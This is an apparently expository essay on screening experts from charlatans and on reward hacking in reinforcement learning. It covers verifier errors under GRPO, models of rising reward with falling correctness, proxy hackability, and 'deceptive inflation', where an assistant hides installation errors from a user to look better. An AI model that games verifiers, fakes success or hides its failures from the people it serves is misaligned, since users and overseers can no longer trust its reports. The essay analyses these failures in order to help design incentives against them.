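Here Bob and Alice share a *common prior*, meaning that they start with the same probabilities for the possible theories. An uninformed Bob can use this prior to work out an average chance and see that he is likely to lose. Without a common prior, he might be sure that the chance is 75% for no good reason and sign the contract.

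Alice could also hire two experts and compare them, much as Lagziel and Lehrer use deposits to compare two fund managers. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) shows that a contract can then attract only the better informed expert, even when the difference is slight. The terms have to suit the pair, so Alice can't offer everyone the same contract.

### Expertise as the ability to find out

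So far an expert has been someone who already knows the probabilities. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) instead defines expertise as the ability to learn them. For example, two advisers may give the same odds on the result of a clinical trial, although only one of them could design a pilot study to refine that estimate. The paper cites a study of geopolitical forecasting tournaments in which people who revised their predictions more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time. How often they revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts.

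In their model, Alice offers a contract and Bob accepts or refuses. If he accepts and is an expert, he may then pay for an investigation, which Alice doesn't see. A charlatan can't investigate. Bob makes his report, the outcome occurs, and they settle the payment. Alice doesn't know which type Bob is or what he believes at the start.

Whitmeyer and Zhang say that a contract *screens* charlatans if every expert is willing to accept it, whatever his initial belief, while a charlatan would refuse it under at least one belief. It *strongly screens* them if a charlatan would refuse it under every belief.

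If experts can't investigate, no contract can separate them from charlatans. An expert's expected payment then depends only on how likely he thinks each outcome is, and a charlatan may think the same. So every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept. This is equivalent to Olszewski and Sandroni's result, because a charlatan accepts under every belief exactly when some random report guarantees that he won't lose on average.

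Strong screening is impossible even when experts can investigate. Suppose a charlatan expects to lose from a contract whatever he believes. Whatever an expert learns, he ends up with a belief that a charlatan could also hold, so he expects to lose too. The cost of investigating adds to his expected loss, so no expert would sign.

Ordinary screening lies between these two results, and Whitmeyer and Zhang achieve it with a contract that Olszewski and Sandroni studied in 2011. Under this contract, Alice pays Bob u, and Bob names the outcome he thinks least likely. If that outcome occurs, he pays her d.

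Suppose a clinical trial has a 75% chance of success if one theory of the treatment is correct, and a 25% chance if the other is. A pilot study points to the correct theory 75% of the time. The study costs 0.05, with d = 1 and u = 0.4875.

A charlatan who thinks the two theories equally likely gives the trial a 50% chance of success. Whichever outcome he names, he expects to receive

0.4875 − 0.5 = −0.0125,

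so he refuses.

An expert who starts with the same belief can run the pilot study and name the outcome that it points away from. He pays the penalty if the study is right about the theory but the trial goes against the odds, or if the study is wrong and the trial follows them. The chance of this is

(3/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 3/4) = 3/8.

He therefore expects to receive

0.4875 − 0.375 − 0.05 = 0.0625,

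and accepts. If he skipped the study he would expect to lose 0.0125, exactly as the charlatan does.

Other beliefs give other results:

| Confidence in the theory that favours success | Charlatan expects | Expert expects | Is the study worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.0125 | 0.0625 | Yes |
| 52% | −0.0025 | 0.0625 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.0375 | 0.0625 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.1375 | 0.1375 | No |
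| 90% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | No |

A charlatan who is 90% sure of one theory accepts the contract. If the other theory is true, he will pay the penalty three times in four and lose about 0.26 on average, but he doesn't expect this when he signs. The contract therefore deters people who know they are ignorant, but not the overconfident.

With these numbers, the contract turns away few charlatans, even among those who are unsure which theory is right. A charlatan refuses only if his confidence in either theory is between 47.5% and 52.5%. Alice can widen that range to between 35% and 65% by cutting the payment u to 0.425, and every expert is still willing to accept. How many charlatans this would stop in practice depends on what they tend to believe, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

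### The size of the penalty and the cost of finding out

The contract works because Alice can raise the penalty without making the investigation more expensive. An investigation that lowers the chance of a penalty by ε is worth dε to the expert. If it costs at most k, he gains from it whenever

d > k/ε.

In the trial example, the pilot study lowers the chance of a penalty from 0.5 to 0.375 for an expert who starts at even odds, so ε = 0.125. With k = 0.05, any penalty above 0.4 is enough. If the study cost 0.50, Alice could set d = 5 and u = 2.45. An undecided charlatan would then expect to lose 0.05, and an undecided expert who ran the study would expect to gain 0.075.

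A larger penalty also lets Alice deter more charlatans if she chooses u to match. When the study costs 0.05, a penalty of 10 and a payment of 3.80 keep every expert willing to accept the contract and deter charlatans whose confidence is between 26% and 74%. No penalty widens this range beyond 25% to 75%, because the pilot study would not change the answer of an expert whose confidence is outside that range.

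Whitmeyer and Zhang require the study to be worthwhile only for experts whose beliefs are near the point where accepting is least attractive, which in this example is even odds. Experts with firmer beliefs will accept without investigating. But Alice can't see what Bob believes and has to offer everyone the same terms, so the same limits on cost and benefit must hold for all the experts near even odds.

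This requirement means that the possible theories must again leave a gap around 50%. Suppose a third theory gave the trial exactly a 50% chance of success, and an expert was almost certain that it was true. Further study would hardly lower his chance of paying the penalty, so he would refuse any payment noticeably below d/2. Babaioff and colleagues need a similar gap, but they use it so that Alice doesn't have to attract anyone who puts the chance at 50%. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, she must still attract experts who are undecided between the other two theories, and she can because they can learn more.

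Charlatans may be able to learn a little too. If the best investigation available to an undecided charlatan lowers his chance of a penalty by at most γ, screening is still possible when γ is small enough, and in particular less than ε. The penalty must then exceed k/(ε − γ). Suppose a free tip lowers a charlatan's chance of a penalty in the trial example from 0.50 to 0.45. The minimum penalty rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. If d = 1 and Alice pays 0.44, an undecided charlatan expects to lose 0.01 and an undecided expert expects to gain 0.015. Screening depends on how much each of them can lower the chance of a penalty, and Whitmeyer and Zhang point out that a less informative study doesn't always lower it by less.

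A related problem is how to make a capable forecaster do the work. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies an analyst who searches a company's accounts for warning signs and can secretly stop at any time. Paying for one final prediction gives the strongest possible incentive to search if a sign settles the question completely, or if only one kind of sign can turn up. In some other cases, Alice does better by asking for reports along the way. A screening contract has to deal with both this problem of hidden action and the problem of hidden type that Whitmeyer and Zhang study, since an expert who signs and then doesn't investigate is no more useful than a charlatan.

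Alice also needs a rough idea of what investigation costs. Any fixed contract limits what an expert can gain by learning more, and if investigation costs more than that, he won't investigate. He then makes the same calculation as a charlatan, and the impossibility result applies again.

A cap on penalties causes the same trouble. If Bob can't pay more than 1, a pilot study that costs 0.20 saves him at most 0.125 in expected penalties, so he won't run it. Whitmeyer and Zhang's construction still works under a cap if the largest possible penalty, multiplied by ε, exceeds the cost of the study. They also assume that Bob is indifferent to risk. A cautious expert might turn down a contract with a large penalty even when he expects to gain from it, so Alice may be unable to raise d as far as the theory allows.

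## How reinforcement learning can reward faked success

A policy in training responds to whatever prompts it receives and gets no reward for opting out, whereas a fund manager or a forecaster can refuse a contract.

Unlike a skilled manager, a skilled policy gives up no outside income when it submits an answer, so a designer can penalise rejected answers without driving it away. This avoids the difficulty that Foster and Young found with escrow deposits. But the designer also loses a way to identify unskilled policies, because none of them reveals its lack of skill by turning down the terms. Unless the designer adds an option to abstain, the result depends on whether the reward makes real or faked success more frequent.

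### Selection without a plan

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, the policy gives several responses to the same prompt and the verifier scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If the verifier accepts one response out of four, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted response gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts all four, they all get zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

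Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this with natural selection. In their model, a type of response becomes more common if it receives more reward than average and rarer if it receives less. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria spread in much the same way, without any understanding of the drug.

Economic terms such as "incentive" and "deter" can describe what training reinforces without implying that the policy thinks about rewards. A person who responds to an incentive knows what is on offer and wants it, whereas a gradient update only changes numbers in a network. In training, a penalty deters faking if adding it makes fakes rarer.

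*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines deception in a way that Scott Emmons, a co-author, calls "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes" (Filan, 2024, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*). Under this definition, a robot that learns by trial and error to win approval by giving people worse beliefs is deceiving them, even if it has no model of them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relies on the economist Milton Friedman's argument that a theorist may treat someone as if he were maximising a quantity, provided that this predicts what he does.

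Calculating rewards shows which way training tends to push a policy, but not how far the policy will go. Skalse and colleagues therefore use "optimising" for a search that tends towards higher reward, without assuming that it finds the highest. If a policy never produces a certain fake during training, the reward that fake would have earned makes no difference.

### The reward gap

Suppose a policy can solve a fraction s of its tasks and submits a fake on all the others. The verifier rejects a correct solution with probability f and accepts a fake with probability a. The policy's average reward per task is then

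s(1 − f) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − f − a).

If the strong policy solves a fraction S of the tasks and the weak one a fraction W, the gap between their rewards is

(S − W)(1 − f − a).

The last factor, known as Youden's index or J, is the average reward for a correct solution (1 − f) minus the average reward for a fake (a). When J is negative, even a policy that could solve a task would earn more by faking it.

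In the example with one hundred tasks, the strong policy solves 80 and the weak one 20. Their average totals depend on the verifier's two error rates as follows:

| a | f | J | Strong earns | Weak earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 87 | 78 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 63 | 72 | −9 |

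A verifier narrows the reward gap between a capable policy and one that fakes success as much by rejecting correct answers as by accepting fakes. A strict verifier that rejects many correct answers may therefore separate the two policies no better than a lenient one.

The same index governs how training changes a single policy. Let b be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. In the model that Rad and colleagues use for GRPO, b changes at the rate

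−η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, b stays where it is, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J stays above zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that in real training, random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when the policy is penalised for moving far from its starting point. It cites one experiment in which the model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4.

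Rad and colleagues' equation also implies that a policy that never answers a prompt correctly will not learn to, however long training lasts, because it produces no correct answers to reinforce. Only fakes can earn a reward on such a prompt. This affects the weak policy most, since it has more of these prompts.

### When training raises the acceptance rate

So far we have treated *a* as a fixed property of the verifier, but it also depends on what the policy submits. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *random* errors, which depend only on whether the answer is right, from *systematic* errors, which depend on a feature of the prompt or response, such as a keyword.

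Suppose a policy cannot solve a certain kind of task, and the verifier accepts 10% of its fakes at random. The accepted fakes share nothing that the rejected ones lack, so one update may favour long answers and the next short ones, and over many updates these effects largely cancel out. Now suppose the verifier instead accepts every fake that contains a certain word, and 10% of them do. An audit before training would measure the same acceptance rate, but every accepted fake now contains the word, so every update makes the word more likely and the acceptance rate a climbs towards 1. With no false alarms, the reward gap between the strong and weak policies shrinks from 54 to 0 as a reaches 1.

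The two policies may also reach different acceptance rates. If the verifier accepts the strong policy's fakes with probability a₁ and the weak policy's with probability a₂, the gap becomes

(S − W)(1 − f) + (1 − S)a₁ − (1 − W)a₂.

In the example, raising a₂ by 0.1 adds 8 to the weak policy's total, while raising a₁ by 0.1 adds 2 to the strong policy's total, because the weak policy has four times as many tasks on which to fake success.

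Once the verifier accepts nearly everything, GRPO gives nearly every response an advantage of zero, so the policy also stops learning to solve the tasks. Egashira and colleagues saw this when they trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted near misses. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly all wrong answers, and improvement stalled.

Systematic false alarms usually do less damage than systematic false acceptances. If a verifier rejects correct answers written in a certain format, a policy can earn more reward by changing the format. Training tends to remove systematic false alarms and multiply systematic false acceptances, because both changes raise the reward.

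The harm also depends on whether the feature that triggers acceptance tends to appear in better or worse responses. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*. They score each response with a perfect verifier, subtract the group's average as GRPO does, and average the results over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these responses tend to be better than the rest. Rewarding a common trigger usually stalls progress if its conditional advantage is positive, but makes the policy worse if it is negative. In one run, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing.

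The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will turn out. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it ended worse. The models may have learned from the one-sided errors to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

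### Rising reward, falling correctness

Moya and colleagues work out when a policy's reward rises while its real performance falls. They assume a fixed verifier with no false alarms and replace the usual noisy training steps with *gradient flow*, in which the policy moves continuously in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest.

Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). Under gradient flow p never falls, but q can rise or fall. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all responses are correct. If training raises the acceptance rate to 70% and the share of those that are wrong to 45%, only 38.5% of all responses are correct, although the reward has risen by a sixth.

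More exactly, if p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change, correctness changes at the rate

(1 − q)p′ − pq′.

The first term is the gain from higher acceptance, and the second is the loss from the shift towards wrong answers. Correctness falls whenever the loss exceeds the gain. Moya and colleagues prove that reward hacking, meaning that a later policy has higher reward and lower correctness than an earlier one, occurs if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment during training.

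They also show what makes q grow. For each of three groups of responses, namely correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), take the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of that group fastest. Call these directions g, h and n. The wrong share grows exactly when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The first term, *leakage*, measures whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. For example, training might make a policy's answers more confident because correct answers tend to sound more confident than rejected ones. If accepted errors sound more confident still, they benefit even more. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they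 become more common.

To see how the terms combine, suppose a policy has only three possible responses, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable score for each. The leakage term is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the wrong share grows if q is above one half and shrinks if it is below. Training therefore favors whichever of the two accepted responses is already more common. Rad and colleagues find a similar "winner-take-all" pattern in GRPO, where the correct response that starts out most likely eventually crowds out the other correct ones. A weak policy is more likely to start with q above one half because it produces few correct responses relative to its accepted errors.

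In a neural network, responses share parameters, and leakage between them can make correctness fall at a much lower starting share of accepted errors. In Moya and colleagues' simulation of a small decision problem, correctness improved when accepted errors began as 10% of accepted responses. At 30% it rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Collecting more data from the same verifier wouldn't reveal the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, responses and verdicts would look the same whether every accepted response were correct or many were wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. These proofs allow for any pattern of errors among the accepted responses. A programmer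 who reads the code can do better because she knows what correct code looks like.

Moya and colleagues then tried ordinary training on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in its last two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

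The researchers had made this outcome easy to reach by training the model, before the reinforcement learning, on a mixture of 30% correct examples, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. The experiment therefore shows how strongly reinforcement learning can amplify a fake that a model already produces, but not whether the model would have found it without those examples.

Properly checking some of the accepted answers prevented the collapse. Moya and colleagues used these audits to train the model away from the errors they found, after removing any part of the update that would slow the rise in acceptance. Because total acceptance rose as before, the probability lost by accepted errors went to correct answers. The model answered 97.2% of test prompts correctly when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. But the theoretical guarantee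 assumes that the audits cover every kind of accepted error the policy produces, which would be hard to ensure on a less artificial task.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

A proxy is *unhackable* if it never reverses the true order of two policies, and such a proxy would be safe to optimise from any starting point. The cleaning robot's proxy for the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, but hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, one robot might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, at 1 against 0.9, although the second has the higher true value, at 1.9 against 1.

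If policies may randomise, and a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy must be best under both rewards and another worst under both. We can rescale each reward to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. Suppose a third policy then scores 0.4 on the true reward and 0.6 on the proxy. A policy that tosses a fair coin once, then follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, scores 0.5 on both rewards. The true reward therefore ranks this mixture above the third policy, while the proxy ranks it below. A suitably weighted coin produces a reversal like this whenever a policy's two scores differ, so unhackable rewards must rank all policies in exactly the same order.

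This argument applies to a policy that can toss the coin once and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that must randomise afresh at every step. It still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. But for a finite set of policies, there is always some proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward and never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies.

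Random verifier errors are harmless when a and f are the same for every policy and J is positive. The average reward, a + sJ, then rises steadily with the true solve rate s, so it ranks policies correctly. If a differs between policies, a weak policy with better fakes can earn a higher average reward than a strong one.

The definition is very strict, because a single tiny reversal makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come near it. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true value. These are seldom a concern because training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety but doesn't show how often hacking will happen or how much harm it will do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy,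 2026) describes an opposite worry that can arise with very capable systems, where simple or random behaviour is safe but great competence makes a flawed objective dangerous.

### Work that the reward doesn't count

A reward can also distort behaviour when no success is faked. A teacher whose pay depends on arithmetic scores may spend less time on writing, even if she teaches arithmetic honestly. Wang and Huang trace the formal version of this idea to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. George Baker showed in 1992 that pay distorts effort when the performance measure imperfectly matches the employer's aims. Economists call the general problem *multitask agency*.

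Wang and Huang apply it to AI systems. A system divides a limited budget of effort, such as computation, among N qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only K of them. Effort has diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. If the designer gives a quality the weight w and the reward gives it the weight r, the system behaves as if its weight were

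λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

Their first proposition is that if returns to effort start out steep enough for every quality to get some effort, each unmeasured quality gets less than the designer would want, and the work as a whole is worth less than it could be.

Suppose a coding system has 100 units of effort to divide between passing the available tests and handling unusual inputs. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the designer values them equally. An even split gives the highest total value, about 14.1. If only the tests count towards the reward, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the system puts 80 units into the tests and 20 into unusual inputs, and the total falls to 13.4. With λ = 0.9, unusual inputs get about 1 unit and the total falls to 10.9.

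This describes a system that has a skill and underuses it, but a small extension also covers mimics. Suppose a weak system gets only a tenth as much quality as a strong one from the same effort on unusual inputs. With λ = 0.5, the weak system puts almost all its effort into the tests and reaches a test quality of about 10.0, compared with 8.9 for the strong system. The total value of its work is about 10.0, compared with 13.4 for the strong system. The weak system scores higher on the tests because it loses less by neglecting unusual inputs.

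Wang and Huang also propose a *distortion index*, which divides the weight that a system acts on by the designer's weight, so that developers can predict which qualities will suffer. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities, so they are wrong to say that a measured quality gets too little whenever the reward gives it less weight than the designer does. In the coding example, lowering r from 1 to 0.8 gives the tests an index of 0.9, but unusual inputs have an index of only 0.5, so the system still puts about 76 units into the tests instead of the ideal 50.

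The second proposition concerns systems that use many tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 qualities and a hundred tools give at least 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool would cover at most 50 of the 55, but at most 500 of the 5,050. The share of qualities that the evaluation covers therefore tends to zero as tools are added, unless the number of checks grows roughly as fast as the square of the number of tools.

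Wang and Huang conclude that hacking must get worse as tools multiply, but this doesn't follow from what they prove. Their first proposition shows that unmeasured qualities suffer, not that the loss grows as the measured share shrinks, and many of the new qualities may hardly matter. They also reject judging the whole result with one overall score, because a single number carries so little information. But a single score that equalled the true value of the work would cause no distortion, though such a score is hard to find.

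Wang and Huang also conjecture that there is a capability threshold below which a system would put all its effort into its work, though it would favour the parts that are measured. Above the threshold, the system would also put effort into making its output harder to evaluate, because further effort on the work would bring diminishing returns. Just past the threshold, a more capable system might produce worse results for its designer. The argument assumes that the evaluation's coverage stays the same or shrinks as systems become more capable. It also assumes that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation rises steadily with capability, which Wang and Huang have not shown in general. Their two propositions neither depend on the threshold nor support it.

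### Looking better than the truth

The robot hand that hovered in front of a ball fooled its evaluators because they saw only one camera view. Lang and colleagues model this situation with an evaluator who observes only part of the sequence of events a policy produces and forms a belief about the rest. She compares two sequences by the value she expects each to have, using the same preference formula as Christiano and colleagues. If the same events always produce the same observations, a reward model trained on enough of these comparisons recovers how good each sequence looks to her. Training then favours the policy whose results look best to her.

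In the main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6 and a failed one −4. Hiding the error lowers the value of a failed installation to −5, because the user doesn't know she has something to repair. Leaving the system alone is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the assistant did nothing or that it hid a failure. The user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she values an empty log at −1.

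A strong assistant succeeds 80% of the time and a weak one 20%:

| Behaviour | Strong: true value | Strong: as it looks | Weak: true value | Weak: as it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system alone | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tries, and shows errors | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 3.8 | 4.6 | −2.8 | 0.4 |

Both assistants look best, and so earn the most reward, when they hide errors. The weak one should leave the system alone, and hiding errors has the lowest true value of anything it can do. When both assistants hide their errors instead of showing them, the gap in their apparent value shrinks from 6 to 4.2, although the gap in their true value grows from 6 to 6.6.

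Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy inflates its results if it makes the evaluator overestimate the outcome by more, on average, than the truly best policy does, and also looks better to her than that policy. They call a second fault *overjustification*, which means accepting a worse outcome in order to correct an evaluator's unduly low opinion. Emmons gives the example of a child who carries a broom through the living room on every trip so his parents will notice him cleaning, even though this takes longer and they are trying to watch television. An assistant might similarly clutter its output with long logs to prove it has been working.

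Their main theorem is that if a policy looks as good as possible to the evaluator but isn't the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because such a policy looks at least as good as the best one but is worth less, so it must have increased the evaluator's errors in its favour or reduced her errors against it.

Judging whether a policy is deceptive by comparing it with the best policy can give odd results. Filan pointed out to Emmons that if the best policy happens to keep people unusually well informed, a policy that merely tells them less could count as deceptive. Emmons replied that the researchers had considered letting users choose a different policy for comparison, but thought a poor choice could too easily distort the meaning. He also believed the theorem would no longer hold.

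The evaluator's beliefs matter as much as what she can see. In the installation example, hiding errors no longer increases the reward once she puts the chance that an empty log hides a failure at 80% or more. If she knew which policy she was judging and how its environment worked, she would discount empty logs correctly, and her judgments of the results would be accurate on average. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic and suggest that developers could instead model what the evaluator doesn't see when they train the reward model. This sometimes recovers the true value of every outcome, but in other cases different sets of values would lead her to make the same choices, so developers could not tell them apart however much feedback she gave.

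## Which penalties separate weak policies from strong ones

A designer who can't correct a verifier's judgment can still subtract a penalty F from the reward whenever the verifier rejects an answer, where an accepted answer earns 1. The penalty changes what a policy learns only if the policy has a better option than faking. A penalty therefore doesn't always hold back a weak policy more than a strong one, even though the verifier rejects more of the weak policy's answers.

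### Why abstention matters

Suppose first that every policy must submit an answer to every task. Its average reward per task is then

(1 + F) × (share of answers accepted) − F.

The penalty stretches the reward scale and shifts it down, but it doesn't change the order of any two policies. If the verifier in the hundred-task example accepts 75% of fakes and rejects 5% of correct solutions, the strong policy earns 91 without a penalty and the weak one earns 79. With F = 4, they earn 55 and −5. The gap grows from 12 to 60, but the random variation in the scores also grows fivefold, so the policies are no easier to tell apart. GRPO standardises each group's scores, which removes both the shift and the stretch, so a penalty of 400 would train the policy exactly as no penalty would.

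Now let the policy abstain and score 0. A fake earns a − (1 − a)F on average, which is less than abstaining earns if F is above a/(1 − a). A correct solution earns (1 − f) − fF, which is more than abstaining earns if F is below (1 − f)/f. The penalty therefore deters fakes without deterring correct solutions when

a/(1 − a) < F < (1 − f)/f.

A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if a + f is less than 1, so Youden's index, J, must again be positive. This range of penalties comes from arithmetic on the invented example, not from a published model.

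With a = 0.75 and f = 0.05, the window for F runs from 3 to 19. At F = 4, on average, a correct solution earns 0.75 and a fake loses 0.25. If both policies submit only what they can solve, the strong one earns 60 and the weak one 15. This four-to-one ratio matches the ratio of tasks they can solve.

The window narrows as fakes improve:

| Penalty F | Correct solution earns | Fake earns, a = 0.75 | Fake earns, a = 0.9375 |
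|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.45 | −1.75 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.15 | −3.25 | −0.06 |
| 20 | −0.05 | −4.25 | −0.31 |

If the weak policy's fakes alone improve to 0.9375, a penalty of 4 no longer deters them. The weak policy then earns 70 and overtakes the strong one, which still earns 60. The lower limit has risen to 15, so the designer could raise the penalty to 16, but the totals would fall to 12 for the strong policy and 3 for the weak one. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6% would then make correct solutions unprofitable too. At a = 0.95 both limits are 19, so no penalty can deter fakes while keeping correct solutions profitable.

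Rewarding abstention can replace the penalty. If abstaining earns 0.8 and a rejected answer earns 0, a fake that passes 75% of the time still earns less on average than abstaining, while a correct solution earns more. The two policies' totals are 92 and 83. Each total is the reward at F = 4 divided by five, plus 0.8 for each task, so training would treat the two schemes alike.

The designer also has to decide what counts as abstaining. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers insurance that charges a company for each risky action its AI agent takes. A malformed command does nothing, so a carelessly written contract would treat it as a safe outcome and charge nothing. The company then gains from an unreliable agent if the average charge exceeds the value of a completed action plus the cost of a failed one. For example, if the average charge is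 5, a completed action is worth 3 and a failed one costs 1, each malformed command leaves the company better off by 1 than a completed action would. A fee of at least 1 per failure removes this gain.

### How sure a policy must be

A policy often can't predict whether its answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student should always guess on such an exam, and under the same scoring, a model that guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, one gave partial credit for "I don't know" and the rest gave none.

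Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.) Some national exams have used similar rules. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly because a single model can then adjust its caution to each test. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others.

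This rule assumes an accurate grader. Kalai and colleagues note that where a language model does the grading, it may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. With an imperfect verifier, submitting pays when the probability of *acceptance* is above F/(1 + F), which is 80% at F = 4. Suppose the verifier still rejects 5% of correct answers. If it catches every wrong answer, the policy needs to be about 84% sure of being right. If wrong answers are polished enough to pass 75% of the time, it needs to be only 25% sure, because

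0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.80.

A penalty therefore deters answers based on how likely they are to pass, whether or not they are fakes. If it deters a fake that passes 75% of the time, it also deters an honest attempt that passes less often. Early in training, a policy might solve a certain kind of problem only once in ten tries. At F = 4, it would lose an average of 3.5 per attempt, even with an accurate verifier. Training would make its attempts rarer, and once it always abstained, it would produce no correct answers to reinforce. A designer might avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves, though fakes would earn reward on average in the meantime.

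The lower limit of the window is a case of an older rule about crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who modelled offenders as weighing the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. A fine deters someone indifferent to risk only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. If a driver saves $10 by not paying for parking and inspectors catch one offender in 20, the fine must be above $200.

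Suppose a fake that passes earns 1 more than abstaining, and the verifier catches one fake in four. To deter faking, the reward for a caught fake must be more than 4 below the reward for one that passes. Losing the reward for passing accounts for 1 of that difference, so the penalty must exceed 3. Becker's rule gives only this lower limit. The upper limit depends on the harm of punishing the innocent, which here means rejecting correct solutions.

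### What the penalty costs each type

A penalty can separate two types of policy only if it lowers the mimic's reward more than the capable policy's, and the difference grows with the penalty. Economists call this *single crossing*, because the curves showing the terms each type would just accept cross only once. A penalty F for each rejected answer lowers the reward on average by (1 − a)F per fake and fF per correct solution. The difference is F × J, which grows with F as long as J is positive.

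*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) applies the idea to firms such as translation agencies and radiology groups that let AI do most of the work. When the AI writes as well as an expert, a client can't tell from a report whether the firm's staff could still catch the AI's errors. A firm can show that its staff could by promising to pay damages if the client proves that an error got through.

In Bauer's illustrative scenario, the AI fails on 25% of jobs, and clients can prove 60% of the failures that staff miss. Skilled staff catch about 84% of failures and unskilled staff about 17%. For every $1 million promised per job, a skilled firm therefore expects to pay about

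0.25 × 0.60 × 0.16 × $1 million = $24,000,

and a mimic about $124,000. Doubling the promise doubles the difference. The promise separates the firms if the extra price that clients will pay for it is more than it costs the skilled firm but less than it costs the mimic.

Insurance can undo this separation. If an insurer covers all the damages and charges every firm the same premium, the promise costs both types the same, however large it is. Partial cover doesn't increase the largest cost difference a firm can create. A firm that passes 90% of the damages to such an insurer can afford to promise ten times as much, but it bears only a tenth of what it promises. If the insurer audits firms and charges mimics more, the promise again costs them more than it costs capable firms. A similar loss of separation could occur in training if several policies work together and all receive the same penalty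 whenever one of them submits a fake.

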